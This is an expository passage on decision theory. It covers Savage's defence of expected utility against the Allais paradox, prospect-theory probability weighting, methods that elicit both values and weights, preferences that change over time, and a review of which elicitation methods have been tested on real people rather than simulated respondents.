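Defenders of expected utility can accept all this evidence about behavior. On their view, the theory describes how people would want to choose after reflection, and an adviser who uses it helps them do so. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, at first made the Allais choices himself. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide the prize, in millions of dollars:

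| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, riskier option | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, safer option | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so only the first 11 tickets can matter. For those tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage concluded that his second answer had been a mistake and changed it.

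*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) reports that the Allais paradox does not always appear with smaller prizes, and that it disappears if the experimenter adds the same large amount to every outcome, perhaps because people particularly dislike ending up with nothing. It also reports that more people follow expected utility when they see the lotteries in a form that makes the independence axiom obvious, which suggests that some violations are mistakes that a better presentation can correct. But in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, many people continued to violate the axiom after reading the argument for it.

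An analyst can apply the defense by showing the respondent the conflict and asking which answer they want to change. Savage's correction, applied to the smaller amounts, implies that u(3,000) is above 0.8, while changing the first answer instead implies that it is below 0.8. If the respondent keeps both answers after seeing the argument, the analyst needs a different model.

### Adding probability weights

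Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, has two parts. A value function v measures gains and losses from a reference point, with v(0) = 0. Weighting functions then replace probabilities with decision weights, using g₂ for gains and g₁ for losses. A lottery that gains x with probability p and otherwise loses y is worth

g₂(p)·v(x) + g₁(1 − p)·v(−y).

When there are several possible gains, the weight of each gain is g₂ applied to the chance of gaining at least that much, minus g₂ applied to the chance of gaining more.

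People typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, from November 2026, uses g(p) = p^0.6 / (p^0.6 + (1 − p)^0.6) in its tests. This formula turns 1% into 6%, 20% into 30% and 80% into 70%. It produces the Allais pattern even if value rises in proportion to money. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth about 2,790, less than 3,000 for sure. But a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth about 1,210, more than a 25% chance of 3,000, which is worth about 1,020.

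The analyst cannot detect these weights with the question format in the running example. Suppose a respondent has this weighting function and v(y) = √y, and compares sure amounts with chances of 100 dollars. One ordinary utility function fits all their answers, with u(0.1) ≈ 0.22, u(0.3) ≈ 0.58 and u(0.5) ≈ 0.81. It is increasing and concave, so it looks plausible, and more questions of the same kind only measure it more precisely. But it wrongly predicts that the respondent will prefer a 25% chance of 30 dollars to a 12% chance of 100 dollars. To detect the problem, the analyst has to include some choices between two uncertain options.

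Prospect theory can also support the prescriptive approach. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001 that analysts use it to correct people's answers, then base their advice on expected utility with the true probabilities. For the respondent above, v(0.1) is about 0.32, so the advice would be to take 10 dollars for sure rather than a 28% chance of 100 dollars, although the respondent would choose the lottery. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether they regard their weighting of probabilities as a mistake.

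Other models explain the Allais choices by changing what counts as an outcome. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), utility can also depend on what the person would have received from the option they rejected. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 can then be worse than getting nothing when both options would probably have paid nothing. The independence axiom holds again for these fuller outcomes, but the analyst has much more to learn, because 11 possible amounts give 121 combinations of the amount received and the amount missed.

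### When values and weights are both unknown

If the respondent takes 10 dollars over a 55% chance of 100 dollars, prospect theory implies only that v(0.1) ≥ g₂(0.55), with the value of 100 dollars set to 1. The respondent may value 10 dollars highly, give a 55% chance little weight, or both.

Choices between two uncertain options are harder to handle because each answer constrains a product of unknowns. If a respondent prefers a 12% chance of 100 dollars to a 25% chance of 30 dollars, then g₂(0.25)·v(0.3) ≤ g₂(0.12). Suppose g₂(0.12) is 0.16. The pair g₂(0.25) = 0.2 and v(0.3) = 0.8 fits this answer, and so does the pair 0.4 and 0.4. Their average, 0.3 and 0.6, does not, because its product is 0.18. The ambiguity set is therefore no longer convex, and a linear program cannot describe it.

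Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory*, avoided the problem by fixing the weighting functions while they elicited the value function. They then allowed for weighting functions close to a standard one, on the grounds that most people's are similar. The November 2026 method instead elicits both, with four types of question:

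| Type | The respondent chooses between | The answer narrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a sure loss and a chance of the largest loss | values and weights for losses |
| 2 | a sure gain and a chance of the largest gain | values and weights for gains |
| 3 | the status quo and a gamble between the largest loss and the largest gain | the value of gains relative to losses |
| 4 | a sure amount and a gamble between some loss and some gain | the whole value function |

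The first two types avoid products because the values of the largest gain and loss are fixed. To choose a question of type 2, the analyst applies the polyhedral method to both curves at once, starting from the analytic center of the remaining set. Several pairs of a sure amount r and a probability p satisfy v(r) = g₂(p) under the central functions, and the analyst picks one. A respondent at the center would be indifferent, so either answer cuts the set through its center.

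In type 3 questions, the analyst adjusts the probability of the gain until the respondent is indifferent to the gamble. For types 3 and 4, the analyst treats the central estimates of the weighting functions as exact. This makes the inequalities linear again, but carries any error in the weights into the later steps. In the worked example, ten type 3 questions gave a ratio of 1.019 between the value of the largest gain and that of the largest loss. The paper gives the true ratio as 1.023, but the functions it specifies for the simulated respondent imply about 1.055.

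The tests used one simulated respondent who followed prospect theory and made no mistakes. After 50 questions each of types 1, 2 and 4, plus the questions of type 3, the elicited functions predicted 98% of choices in new pairs, but most of these pairs were probably easy to predict. Each compared a sure amount with a lottery over two others, and judging by the description, all three amounts were drawn independently. In two-thirds of such pairs, the sure amount is better or worse than both lottery outcomes, so anyone who knows that the respondent prefers more money can predict the choice. Tossing a coin for the rest would give about 83% correct overall. A 98% score therefore means about two wrong predictions in the 33 or so pairs out of every 100 that test anything more, which is still good but took more than 150 answers.

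The researchers also tested what happens if an analyst wrongly assumes that this respondent follows expected utility theory. From 40 questions on, the set of utility functions no longer contained the respondent's true value function. After 50 questions, the analyst overestimated how much cash the respondent would need to make a risky position acceptable. But the more general model requires more computation. Calculating a single worst case exactly with ten scenarios took about 32 minutes, while approximations took from 10 seconds to 2 minutes.

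### Preferences that change

A person's utility function can also change between the questionnaire and the decision. Liu and colleagues give the example of wearing a mask, which was worth far more to most people at the peak of the COVID-19 epidemic than in normal times. They keep a separate ambiguity set for each history of events. With three decisions and two possible events between consecutive decisions, there are seven histories to ask about, so ten questions for each would make 70.

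Separate sets also solve a problem with worst-case planning. Suppose a respondent will receive 10 dollars today and choose tomorrow between a guaranteed 40 dollars and a 70% chance of 100 dollars. Suppose also that only two utility functions are still possible, and that the plan should maximize the lowest total utility over both days.

| | First function | Second function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
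| Both days, choosing the certain 40 dollars | 0.50 + 0.67 | 0.20 + 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Both days, choosing the 70% chance | 0.50 + 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Tomorrow only, the certain 40 dollars | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Tomorrow only, the 70% chance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Today the rule recommends planning to take the 40 dollars, but tomorrow it recommends the lottery, although nobody has learned anything new. Liu and colleagues prove that such reversals cannot occur if the worst function is chosen separately for each situation, which also lets the analyst solve the problem backward from the last decision. The drawback is extra caution for someone whose preferences do not change, because the analyst then considers combinations such as the second function today and the first tomorrow.

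Other changes have no visible cause. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Hannah, who can't decide between two jackets. She values jacket A at 0.9 in one mood and 0.4 in another, while B is always worth 0.5 to her. Her answers would contradict each other and leave an ordinary ambiguity set empty. The researchers treat her utility function as random and keep a set of plausible probabilities for her moods. If her past purchases suggest that she is in the first mood at least half the time, A has an average utility of at least 0.65, so they recommend A. A worst-case rule over the two moods would choose B, because A could be worth only 0.4.

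Averaging makes sense for a jacket that Hannah will wear in both moods. It is harder to justify for an irreversible choice such as surgery, where the patient may have to live with a decision made in a passing mood. Averaging also assumes that utilities in different moods are on the same scale, which raises the same difficulty as adding up the utilities of different people. The analyst also has to question the person on several occasions to estimate how often each mood occurs.

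### Who answered the questions

Most of the main methods have been tested only on simulated respondents:

| Method | Respondents in the tests |
|---|---|
| Worst-case portfolio rules (Armbruster and Delage) | Simulated investor |
| Maximum utility split (Chen and colleagues) | Simulated, with no mistakes |
| Quasi-concave choice functions (Haskell and colleagues) | Simulated government department that follows expected utility |
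| Maximum likelihood (Chen and Liu) | Simulated, with response errors |
| Elicitation for prospect theory | Simulated, with no mistakes |
| Polyhedral questions for weighted sums (Toubia and colleagues) | Simulated, and 330 people |
| Questions planned for the worst case (Vayanos, Johnston and colleagues) | Simulated, and 193 people |

Simulations can show that the calculations work and which questions are most efficient for a respondent who fits the model. But when the simulated respondent is risk-averse by design, assuming risk aversion can only help. The faster convergence of the maximum utility split is evidence about people with a stable concave utility function who answer without error. For someone who distorts probabilities, the same questions would lead just as quickly to the wrong function.

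Both methods that were tested on people value an option as a weighted sum of its attributes. In 2003, Toubia and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions in a field test where people picked a real laptop bag worth about $100, and the results supported the polyhedral questions. In the triage experiment by Johnston and colleagues, the algorithm's questions won by 94 people to 61. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 100 experiments, so the advantage is probably real.

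Neither experiment tested a utility curve for money or a choice between lotteries. The same design could do so by letting people choose between the portfolios that two methods recommend for them. If only 55% of people prefer one method's portfolio, researchers would need about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. They would also have to word the final choice in more than one way, since a preference that depends on the description would be weak evidence for either method.
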